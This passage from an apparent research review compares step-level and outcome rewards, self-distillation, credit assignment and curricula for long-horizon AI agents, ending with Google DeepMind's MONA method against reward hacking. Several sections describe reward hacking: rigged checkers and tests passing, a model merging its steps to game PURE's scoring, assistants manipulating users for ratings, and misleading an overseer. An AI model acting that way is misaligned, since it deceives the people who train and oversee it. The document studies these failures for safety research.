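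The outcome reward model complicates the comparison. It learned only from final answers, but its scores agreed with human judgments of the steps more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model to learn than working out the answer. When they used this reward model for reinforcement learning, starting from the five-example model, faulty reasoning fell to 5.5% without any human labels on steps.

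They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In maths, bad reasoning rarely produces a right answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards good reasoning. But an assistant trained to get high satisfaction ratings might do so by manipulating the user. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere. They also point out that if users rate each action separately, an assistant gains nothing from making users easier to please later.

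In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported a better result for step feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder collection. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, so each of these contained at least one mistake that the model had failed to detect. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

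The final process reward model, built on GPT-4, estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model write many solutions to each of 500 problems, then checked the answer of the highest-scoring solution to each problem. The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

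The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the study added a controlled comparison. The large process model, instead of human labelers, labeled the same solutions for several small reward models. Some learned from a label for each step and others from a single label for the whole solution. Step labels worked better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier DeepMind study found little difference in final answers because it had few step labels. Their own curves suggest that a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels give similar results.

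This experiment tested selection and did not include reinforcement learning. The model that wrote the solutions never learned from the scores, so it could not learn which solutions the scorer overrated. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes this unclear, because it announces a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It also calls the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performed better, "at least in the math domain". It was still unknown whether that would hold once a model trained against the scorer.

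### Why DeepSeek set step scorers aside

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model mostly on outcomes that a program could check. One version, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning and solved 77.9% of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base, solved 39.2%.

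*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping step scorers. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A line of algebra is a natural step, but there are no such clear divisions when a model tries an idea, sets it aside and returns to it two pages later. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels from models can be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer will exploit the scorer's mistakes, and retraining the scorer takes more computing and complicates the process.

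DeepSeek's team found that step scorers were good at ranking finished answers, which fits the OpenAI result. But during reinforcement learning, the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. The team added that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

When steps are hard to define, a model can exploit that to game the reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) presents PURE, a method for training on step scores that judges a solution by its weakest step instead of adding up the scores. In one training run, documented in *Logs of PURE*, the average subtracted from each score was calculated in a way that happened to favor answers with fewer steps. The model learned to write fewer and longer steps until its whole answer was one very long step, which removed the division into steps that step feedback depends on.

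Adding some outcome feedback to step feedback can help, but in the same logs, adding more did not steadily improve the result. A model trained on 8,000 problems with step scores averaged 48.3% on five maths benchmarks when 80 of the problems also had checked final answers, 53.3% when 800 did, and 50.9% when all 8,000 did.

Outcome rewards remain standard where answers can be checked. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe one reward per attempt as the dominant method and cite reports on OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi and Olmo as examples of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. Developers have also adopted another kind of dense feedback, in which a strong model guides a weaker one token by token. *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that Alibaba's Qwen team used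 this method for its Qwen3 models, and that DeepSeek used a form of distillation to combine specialist models in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

### Rewards for each part of a long document

A research report has no final answer for a program to check, so its outcome reward also depends on someone's judgement, and outcome feedback loses the main advantage it has in maths. In *Breaking the Long Horizon* (November 2026), Xu, Hao and colleagues compared a single reward for a whole report with a reward for each part. They call the parts "paragraphs", but each is a titled section of about 1,500 tokens, and a typical report has four or five.

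For each section, the model writes eight candidates that continue the same preceding text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each candidate from 0 to 5 on whether it sticks to the section title, whether it follows smoothly from what came before and whether it addresses the user's question. The reward r is the average of the three. Training then compares the candidates through the advantage

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

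where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, a candidate with a reward of 4.2 has an advantage of about +1.4, and one with a reward of 3.0 has an advantage of about −1. With a single reward for the whole report, training would reinforce a weak section in an otherwise good report.

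The optimization horizon here is a single section. The text before each section comes from a reference report, not from the model's own earlier work, so a section's reward can't reflect whether it makes later sections easier or harder to write. The score for smooth continuation measures only how well the section follows the text before it. If early sections had a large effect on later ones, this method would not account for it.

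Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on the 100 research questions in DeepResearch Bench, scored from 0 to 100. Their outcome reward was a single overall score. To see how much the three-part rubric contributed, they also trained a version in which each section received one overall score.

| Model | Before training | One reward per report | One overall score per section | Three-part rubric per section |
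|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

Rewarding each section worked best with all three models. But on the largest model, scoring each section instead of the whole report added only 0.45 points, and the better rubric added another 2.36. On the two smaller models, the shorter horizon accounted for about half of the gain. So part of the apparent advantage of short-horizon feedback comes from the better rubric.

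Xu and colleagues ran another control to separate credit assignment from variance. They scored every section with the rubric but gave all the sections in a report the same advantage, based on the sum of their scores. They also sampled more candidates, in line with the number of sections, to reduce noise. This version scored 34.16 on Qwen3-8B, better than the 33.42 for a single overall score but worse than the 35.61 for separate section rewards. They conclude that variance alone can't explain the difference, because each section's update still includes the rewards of all the others.

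That conclusion is probably too strong. If sections don't affect each other, the other sections' rewards add only noise. When that noise grows in proportion to the number of sections, increasing the number of samples in the same proportion cancels it. But Xu and colleagues say that section scores tend to rise and fall together, which can make the noise grow with the square of the number of sections, so there may have been too few extra samples. This matters little for a trainer with a fixed budget, since the separate rewards worked better either way.

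A bigger concern is that Gemini supplied both the training rewards and the main test scores. This may have favored section training, because the model trained on Gemini's detailed section scores had the best opportunity to learn what Gemini scores highly, though Xu and colleagues argue that any bias in Gemini affects all the methods equally. They repeated the test for Qwen3-8B with a Qwen model as the evaluator. The order stayed the same, with scores of 33.95 before training, 35.01 after outcome training and 36.20 after section training. But the lead of section training over outcome training fell from 2.19 points to 1.19, and its gain over the untrained model fell from 6.12 to 2.25. On insight, one of the benchmark's categories, section training improved on the untrained model by almost 7 points in Gemini's scores but showed no improvement in the Qwen evaluator's.

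Three human annotators also ranked the reports for all 100 questions without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred section training to outcome training in 56% of comparisons. The paper also gives average ranks of 1.84 for section training, 2.41 for outcome training and 2.72 for the untrained model. These can't all be right, because they add up to 6.97 and the average ranks of three reports must add up to 6. The pairwise preferences imply average ranks of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16. People therefore seem to prefer the section-trained model by a fairly small margin.

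When Xu and colleagues varied the number of sections on Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 34.26 with two sections to 36.95 with six, then fell to 33.58 with ten. They suggest that very short sections make the whole document less coherent. Training with section rewards was more stable and reached the target quality in 4.4 hours, while outcome training was still unstable after 5.6 hours.

### A teacher that scores every token

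On-policy distillation takes short-horizon feedback to its limit. A smaller model, the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is

r = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

where each π is the probability that the model gives the token after the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is about −3.9. If the two agree, the reward is zero.

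In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student model treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows from what the student has already written. An outcome reward would have penalized every token equally.

Training uses a discount factor of zero, so each token's update depends only on its own score. Thinking Machines tried including the scores of later tokens and found no improvement. This is good evidence that a one-step horizon doesn't have to hurt performance when the scorer is good enough. The teacher has already learned, partly from outcomes, which lines of reasoning tend to work, so its probabilities work somewhat like a forecast of later success. They serve as the accurate value estimate that lets a trainer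 look only one step ahead.

On-policy distillation needed much less computing than reinforcement learning in two comparisons. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning brought a model to 67.6% on AIME 2024 with 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% with 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and needed 50 to 100 times less computing.

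The second experiment, however, relied on an existing teacher. It measures how much training a model needs to learn a strategy that reinforcement learning has already found, and leaves out the training needed to find it. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for strategies, and distillation as a shortcut once they have been found. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it still has to do the search.

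Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable", in the sense that the student can only score well by doing what the teacher would probably do. This protects against tricks the teacher would not use, but if the teacher learned to rig its tests when it was trained with outcome feedback, the student would get high scores for rigging them too.

### Models that teach themselves

Hübotter and colleagues found a way to do without the stronger teacher. Their method, SDPO, uses the same model in both roles. The model first attempts a problem. The training program then shows it the attempt together with some feedback, such as an error message reporting a division by zero on line 73, and recomputes the probability of every token in the attempt. The advantage of a token is

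A = log [ π(token, with feedback) / π(token, without feedback) ]

Training makes tokens less likely if they look worse in light of the feedback. If there is no error message, a successful attempt at the same problem can serve as the feedback. The extra scoring takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science and tool-use tests that gave no written feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. After five hours of training on chemistry, Olmo3-7B scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, but GRPO was about three points ahead on biology and tool use.

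SDPO scores each token in hindsight, after the model has seen the test results or a successful solution. It therefore has the efficiency of dense feedback but lacks the restraint of foresight approval. If an assistant's rigged checker made all the tests pass, the feedback would indicate success, and nothing in the method would discourage the rigging.

The token scores are also less precise than they look. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined self-distillation on programming tasks and identified the token in each attempt on which teacher and student disagreed most. In 45 to 71% of cases, that token was unrelated to the program's logic and was part of something like a comment or a function description. It was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

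An experiment in the same paper suggests why the training still works. When the researchers replaced only that token with the teacher's choice and let the student continue, the student solved 9.9% of the problems, compared with 13.3% when the teacher wrote the entire continuation. Changing a word in a comment can apparently improve the rest of the program, even though the original word wasn't the mistake. Dense feedback can thus improve results without correctly identifying what went wrong. That is fine for a developer who only wants higher scores, but token scores may be unreliable for inspecting or explaining an agent's errors.

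### Using step scores to divide up the credit

Self-distillation is harder with agents that act over many turns. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, August 2026) tested it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which agents do household tasks in up to 50 turns. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 28.1% success with self-distillation alone, against 75.0% with GRPO. The paper argues that one reason is that advice from a successful attempt may not fit the situation in another attempt. For example, a plan that assumes the agent has not picked up the wrong object gives little help to an agent that already has.

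Two methods from 2026 therefore let the outcome decide whether an attempt was good and use step scores to divide the credit among its actions. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published theirs in March. After a successful attempt, the model sees the successful ending and recomputes how likely it would have been to take each action. In theory, the credit for an action should be its return multiplied by

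ρ = P(action, given the successful ending) / P(action)

An action that becomes more likely once the ending is known probably helped cause that ending, so ρ is above 1 and the action gets more credit. In practice, Tan and colleagues replace the denominator of ρ with the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt. If four actions have a hindsight probability of 0.9 and a fifth has 0.3, the average is 0.78, so ρ is about 1.15 for each of the four and 0.38 for the fifth. This approximation is rough because an obvious action that the model would have taken anyway can get a ρ above 1, even though knowing the ending doesn't change its probability.

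The method adds this hindsight credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage. It ignores negative hindsight credit in successful attempts, so a doubtful judgment about one action can't turn success into a penalty. The additional scoring takes about 8% of the training time. Agents trained this way also wasted fewer actions, averaging about 5.8 steps per attempt in WebShop, a simulated online store, compared with 7.8 with GRPO.

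TASPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, ties the step scores more tightly to the outcome. A separate model reads the successful attempts at a task, extracts advice from them and keeps only the advice that fits the attempt under review. The agent's own model then computes how much more or less likely each action becomes with that advice in view. TASPO converts the results into weights and multiplies the attempt's advantage by them:

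A_t = A · w_t, with 1 − ε ≤ w_t ≤ 1 + ε and an average weight of 1

Here A is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, w_t is the weight for turn t, and ε, which is below 1, limits how far a weight can move. In a successful attempt with A = 1, four actions might get advantages of 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 1 each. In a failed attempt with A = −1, the action that fits the advice best might get −0.7 and the one that fits it worst −1.3. No action in a successful attempt gets a negative advantage, even if its step score is very low.

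| Method | Model | ALFWorld success, GRPO → new method | WebShop success, GRPO → new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% → 87.0% | 56.8% → 68.5% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1% → 66.5% | 43.0% → 64.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 74.2% → 86.3% | 63.3% → 78.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% → 90.0% | 75.0% → 76.4% |

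The gains over plain GRPO are large in most rows, but the comparisons have weaknesses. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from earlier papers. Their method also did only slightly better than GiGPO, an older method that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. GiGPO reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop with the 7B model. In Jia and colleagues' theorem, this kind of overlap between attempts makes outcome feedback efficient, and there is far more of it in a simulated house than in free-form text. Yang and colleagues left blank the values of ε and of another setting that controls the weights, so others can't reproduce their results exactly.

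Yang and colleagues also tested whether outcome feedback should remain the main training signal. On ALFWorld with the 3B model, adding a self-distillation objective to GRPO gave 81.7%, while using the same kind of signal only to reweight GRPO's advantages gave 87.9% in that comparison. Distillation from a much larger outside teacher, Qwen3-32B, reached 83.6%. Weighting whole actions gave 86.3%, compared with 79.7% for weighting individual tokens, perhaps because an environment responds only to complete commands.

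These methods keep the long optimization horizon and its risks because the outcome still sets the direction of training. If the final check accepts a rigged result, TASPO gives every action in the attempt positive credit, including the rigging. The hindsight method might give the rigging extra credit, since rigging is the sort of action that becomes more likely once the model is told the attempt succeeded. Both methods help an agent learn more efficiently from the outcome, but the developer still has to choose which outcome to reward.

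These methods also need some successful attempts. TASPO takes its advice from successful attempts at the same task, and when a group has none it falls back on plain GRPO, which provides no training signal when all the attempts fail identically. The hindsight credit in Tan and colleagues' method is a multiple of the final reward, so it is zero whenever the reward is zero. If a task is so long that the agent never finishes it, neither method helps the agent start learning.

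## Experiments on learning long tasks from short ones

If an agent never finishes day-long jobs, its developer can train it on shorter ones, where it succeeds more often and gets feedback sooner. Whether this is enough depends on how much a long job resembles a series of short ones.

### From step accuracy to task length

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time at p = 0.99 and about 90% of the time at p = 0.999. Solving for n gives the length of task that a model completes with a chosen success rate s:

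n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 35 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 139 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one point on a one-step test, but it can do tasks ten times as long.

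If the formula held exactly, training on single steps would be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline and writes the chance of getting through N steps as

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

where λ_t is the chance that the task fails at step t if it hasn't failed already. The simple formula assumes that λ is the same at every step. An agent that can repair its mistakes has a lower λ than its error rate suggests, while an agent that gets confused as its records pile up has a λ that rises.

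Real agents can do better or worse than the baseline predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested agents on chains of up to 20 jobs that involve calls to web services. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single jobs, so the baseline predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-job chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grader checks only the last job in a chain and the earlier jobs it depends on. The rest probably arises because a model that succeeds at the early jobs in a simulated service tends to succeed at the later ones too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that Qwen3 30B did worse than the baseline. The model solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of those.

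*Beyond pass@1* suggests that agents persist in their errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong, though this may partly be because many steps go wrong on hard tasks. Agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. This persistence makes recovery less likely, and long tasks leave more room for a first mistake. It doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake.

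### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues separated the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to make one. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the necessary knowledge, and the sequence of words supplied the plan.

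Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model's chance would have stayed at about 50% or higher for 69 turns. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

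To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the record had no errors, accuracy had fallen somewhat by turn 100 in the smaller models, but barely at all in models with over 200 billion parameters. Adding more errors to the record lowered accuracy in models of every size, probably because a language model learns in pre-training to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

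Qwen3 models that reason before they answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or that the models may benefit from working out each turn from scratch because they can't see their earlier reasoning. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

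Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one per 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one per 2,000, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in step accuracy led to a fivefold difference in the number of additions. The researchers consider success on this task necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one plan may work.

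### Joining short problems into long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on short problems improves performance on long ones. They made long problems by chaining grade-school math questions from GSM8K so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In one example, a babysitter's pay ($10) sets the price of a wallet, the money still needed to buy the wallet ($5) sets the length of a letter, and the model has to work out how many pages the letter-writer fills in a year (1,040). The reward depends only on the last answer.

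Their model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the chance of still being right after problem j as

s_j = p · σ_j · s_{j−1}

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σ_j is the reliability of whatever else the chain demands at that point, such as keeping track of earlier results. For the second problem, σ was about 0.51. Some of the shortfall may have a duller cause, since substituting one answer into the next question can produce awkward numbers.

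Training followed a curriculum that got harder in stages, with 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The baselines in this table used the same amount of computing, and the figures are percentages of test chains solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
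| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems improved accuracy on those problems but had almost no effect on chains. With the curriculum, σ for the second problem rose to about 0.79. Better single-problem accuracy alone would have raised success on two-problem chains to only about 38%, so most of the gain came from the model getting better at handling the chain itself. In *R-Horizon* (2025), reinforcement learning on single competition mathematics problems similarly raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 36.6 points but on pairs of chained problems by only 9.1.

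Skill at chaining carried over to longer chains. After training on chains of up to four problems, the model solved 9.2% of five-problem chains, and training on five-problem chains added only 0.6 points. The model also solved a few chains of eight, a length it had never seen in training. When Motwani and colleagues allowed 128 attempts at each chain of six to eight, the curriculum model still solved clearly more than the original model, while the model trained on single problems did no better than the original. This suggests that the model learned something new from the curriculum, beyond becoming more reliable at what it could already do.

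There were gains on harder and unfamiliar problems too.

| Test | Before training | Single problems | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| Putting sentences in order | 9.6% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Questions about very long documents | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

The doubling on AIME amounts to fewer than two more problems solved out of 30. Accuracy fell slightly on geometry, from 3.7% to 2.6%, and on the Game of Life, a grid simulation, from 76.2% to 74.9%.

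Motwani and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, why the order of training matters. With a reward only at the end, the strength of the training signal relative to its noise is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. The number of attempts needed for a useful update on full-length chains therefore grows exponentially with length, as with Ren and Xie's combination lock. With a curriculum, the number grows only in proportion to length, as it does with a correct reward at every step, because the learner in effect masters one step before moving to the next.

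The proof assumes that the learner masters each stage before moving on. A model would need to be about 87% reliable on each problem to solve half of all five-problem chains. Each stage in the experiment lasted a fixed 200 updates, and the final model still failed on nine out of ten five-problem chains.

The problems in *h1* are short, but the feedback is not short-horizon. In the last stage, a single reward based on the fifth answer is used to train every token in the solutions to all five problems, so the optimization horizon grows with the chain. The method also depends on exact answers, which the developer gets automatically by joining problems whose answers are known. A day-long database job has no such answer key, and joining several smaller jobs won't produce one unless the result of each job fully determines the next.

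### Cutting up tasks that are too long

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead started with tasks so long that their records don't fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In PaperBench, its main benchmark, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and tries to reproduce the results in code, which can take over 12 hours. A judge model scores the code against a detailed rubric, so unfinished work earns partial credit.

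Liu and colleagues first trained their 106-billion-parameter agent to imitate thousands of long runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They cut each run into overlapping pieces that fit into the context window and put the task description and the agent's reading of the paper at the start of every piece. They then used reinforcement learning, limiting each attempt to two hours at first, then four, then six. An agent that can't finish a 12-hour task can learn this way because the judge scores whatever exists when time runs out.

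| Stage | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 |
| After imitating long runs in pieces | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| With a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| With a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation accounts for 17.3 of the 24 points. It also raised the average number of turns per attempt from 115 to 733, so a large part of what the agent learned may have been to keep working. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model the agent imitated, scores 69.8. The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret because each later stage had both more training and a longer time limit, and there is no comparison with a six-hour limit from the start.

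Other agent experiments give reasons for raising the limit gradually. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents with a limit of five steps learned quickly but got worse with further training, while agents with longer limits learned slowly because the signal was noisier. The right limit also seems to depend on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a test of tool use.

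The skills from PaperBench transferred weakly to other tasks. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 314 of the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and 8 of the 48 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, up from 7. Differences that small could be due to chance. On a set of 300 security tasks, the number solved rose from 15 to 23.

KLong is evidence that an agent can learn a very long task without training on a whole attempt at once. But the agent trained on pieces of complete long runs by a stronger model, so KLong doesn't show that an agent can learn long tasks from short ones.

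### Adding hints to the environment

*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) changes what the agent sees during training without changing the length of the task or the reward, which depends only on final success. For example, an agent that has to test whether an object conducts electricity might waste all its steps searching a classroom, so the training environment sometimes adds a hint that it should enter the laboratory. For the first 100 updates, the agent gets such hints about actions early in an attempt. For the next 100, it gets fuller descriptions of the situation later in an attempt, such as a note that part of a circuit still has no power. Each kind of help appears with a probability of one half.

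Yuan and colleagues used three algorithms to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on BFCL and on SciWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. They then tested the agents without help. Training with hints beat ordinary training in all six combinations of model and algorithm, by an average of 2.8 points. The best SciWorld result rose from 53.9% to 60.9%.

Like step feedback, the hints supply knowledge about intermediate steps, but the final result still determines the reward. A misleading hint may therefore waste an attempt, but it does not become part of the goal as a misleading step reward does. Someone still has to know which action would help, which is easy in a simulated laboratory but much harder in open-ended work.

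Hints also fail if they don't lead to any successes. On AppWorld, neither model received any positive rewards, with or without hints. Small models can learn in this environment, since *Elastic Horizon* trained one with 7 billion parameters to an average success rate of 39.5%, though its set-up may have differed. Milestone rewards avoid the problem by giving credit for partial progress. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that training with such rewards raised Gemma3-12B's success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%.

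### Memory, recovery, planning and doubt

In these experiments, the ability to carry intermediate results forward transfers best, but deciding which results matter is a separate skill. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate correct four-action jobs on data tables. It completed all 20 test jobs of that length, 5 of 20 with eight actions and none with sixteen. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next action, the model completed all 20 of the eight-action jobs and 18 of the sixteen-action ones. It had learned the actions but couldn't pick out the relevant tables as more accumulated.

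Hiding irrelevant information during training doesn't teach a model to filter it out for itself. Models trained on sixteen-action jobs with the irrelevant tables hidden completed 50 of 50 test jobs when those tables were hidden and none when everything was visible. This may be a weakness of small models, since one with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of 20 sixteen-action jobs with everything visible and no special training. KLong also fixes in advance what stays in the context, so its results provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn to choose.

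Agents learn to recover from mistakes partly by seeing the later stages of a task. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an agent on the openings of a stronger model's runs, cut off at different lengths. With the first 4,000 tokens of each run, the agent succeeded in 78 test attempts and had recovered from an error in 61 of them. With 12,000 tokens, it succeeded in 111 attempts and had recovered from an error in 82 of them. Training on 16,000 tokens produced no more successes and made successful attempts longer. The best result, 126 successes, came from training on short openings first and then on selected longer runs.

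These experiments mostly don't test planning. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan, the chains in *h1* list their problems in order, and Nie and colleagues offered two actions at each step, one of them correct. The gains on AIME suggest that some planning ability may carry over, since those problems aren't divided into parts. Rahman and colleagues found that failures usually start with errors of reasoning and planning, and that invalid actions, though more common, mostly follow from those errors. An agent could therefore become very reliable at the steps these experiments measure and still fail because it plans badly.

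None of these studies gives an agent the wrong goal and rewards it for noticing. The nearest test is a part of BFCL in which the user leaves out information the agent needs, so the agent should ask for it instead of going ahead. In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, training with hints lowered the score on these tasks from 41% to 34%, and they suspect that hints make agents too ready to follow whatever they are told. Across all six comparisons, the score fell in three, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Hints improved the average score in all six, so better performance on well-specified tasks did not reliably make the agents better at noticing when a request was incomplete.

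## Experiments on reward hacking with short optimization horizons

Outcome feedback rewards every step that led to a good result, including any step that rigged the final check. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a shorter optimization horizon prevents such hacks even when nobody can detect them. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), looks only one step ahead in training and replaces later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later.

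### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected return, which includes the current reward and all the later ones. Purely myopic training keeps only the current reward. MONA maximizes

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action and rᴬ is the foresight approval. The overseer can use a scoring model, a panel of people or a whole research project to produce the approval, but must not look at what the action actually led to.

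This requires little change to the training program. After collecting attempts, the trainer splits each one into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual algorithm as if every step were a complete attempt. A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response that it could react to.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a theorem about what ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA each encourage an agent to influence. An agent has a control incentive over something, such as a later state or reward, if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. This requires a causal chain from the action, through that state or reward, to a reward that counts toward the score. In ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. With MONA, an action still affects later rewards, but they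 don't count toward that action's score. The agent therefore has a control incentive only over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by making the overseer easier to mislead later.

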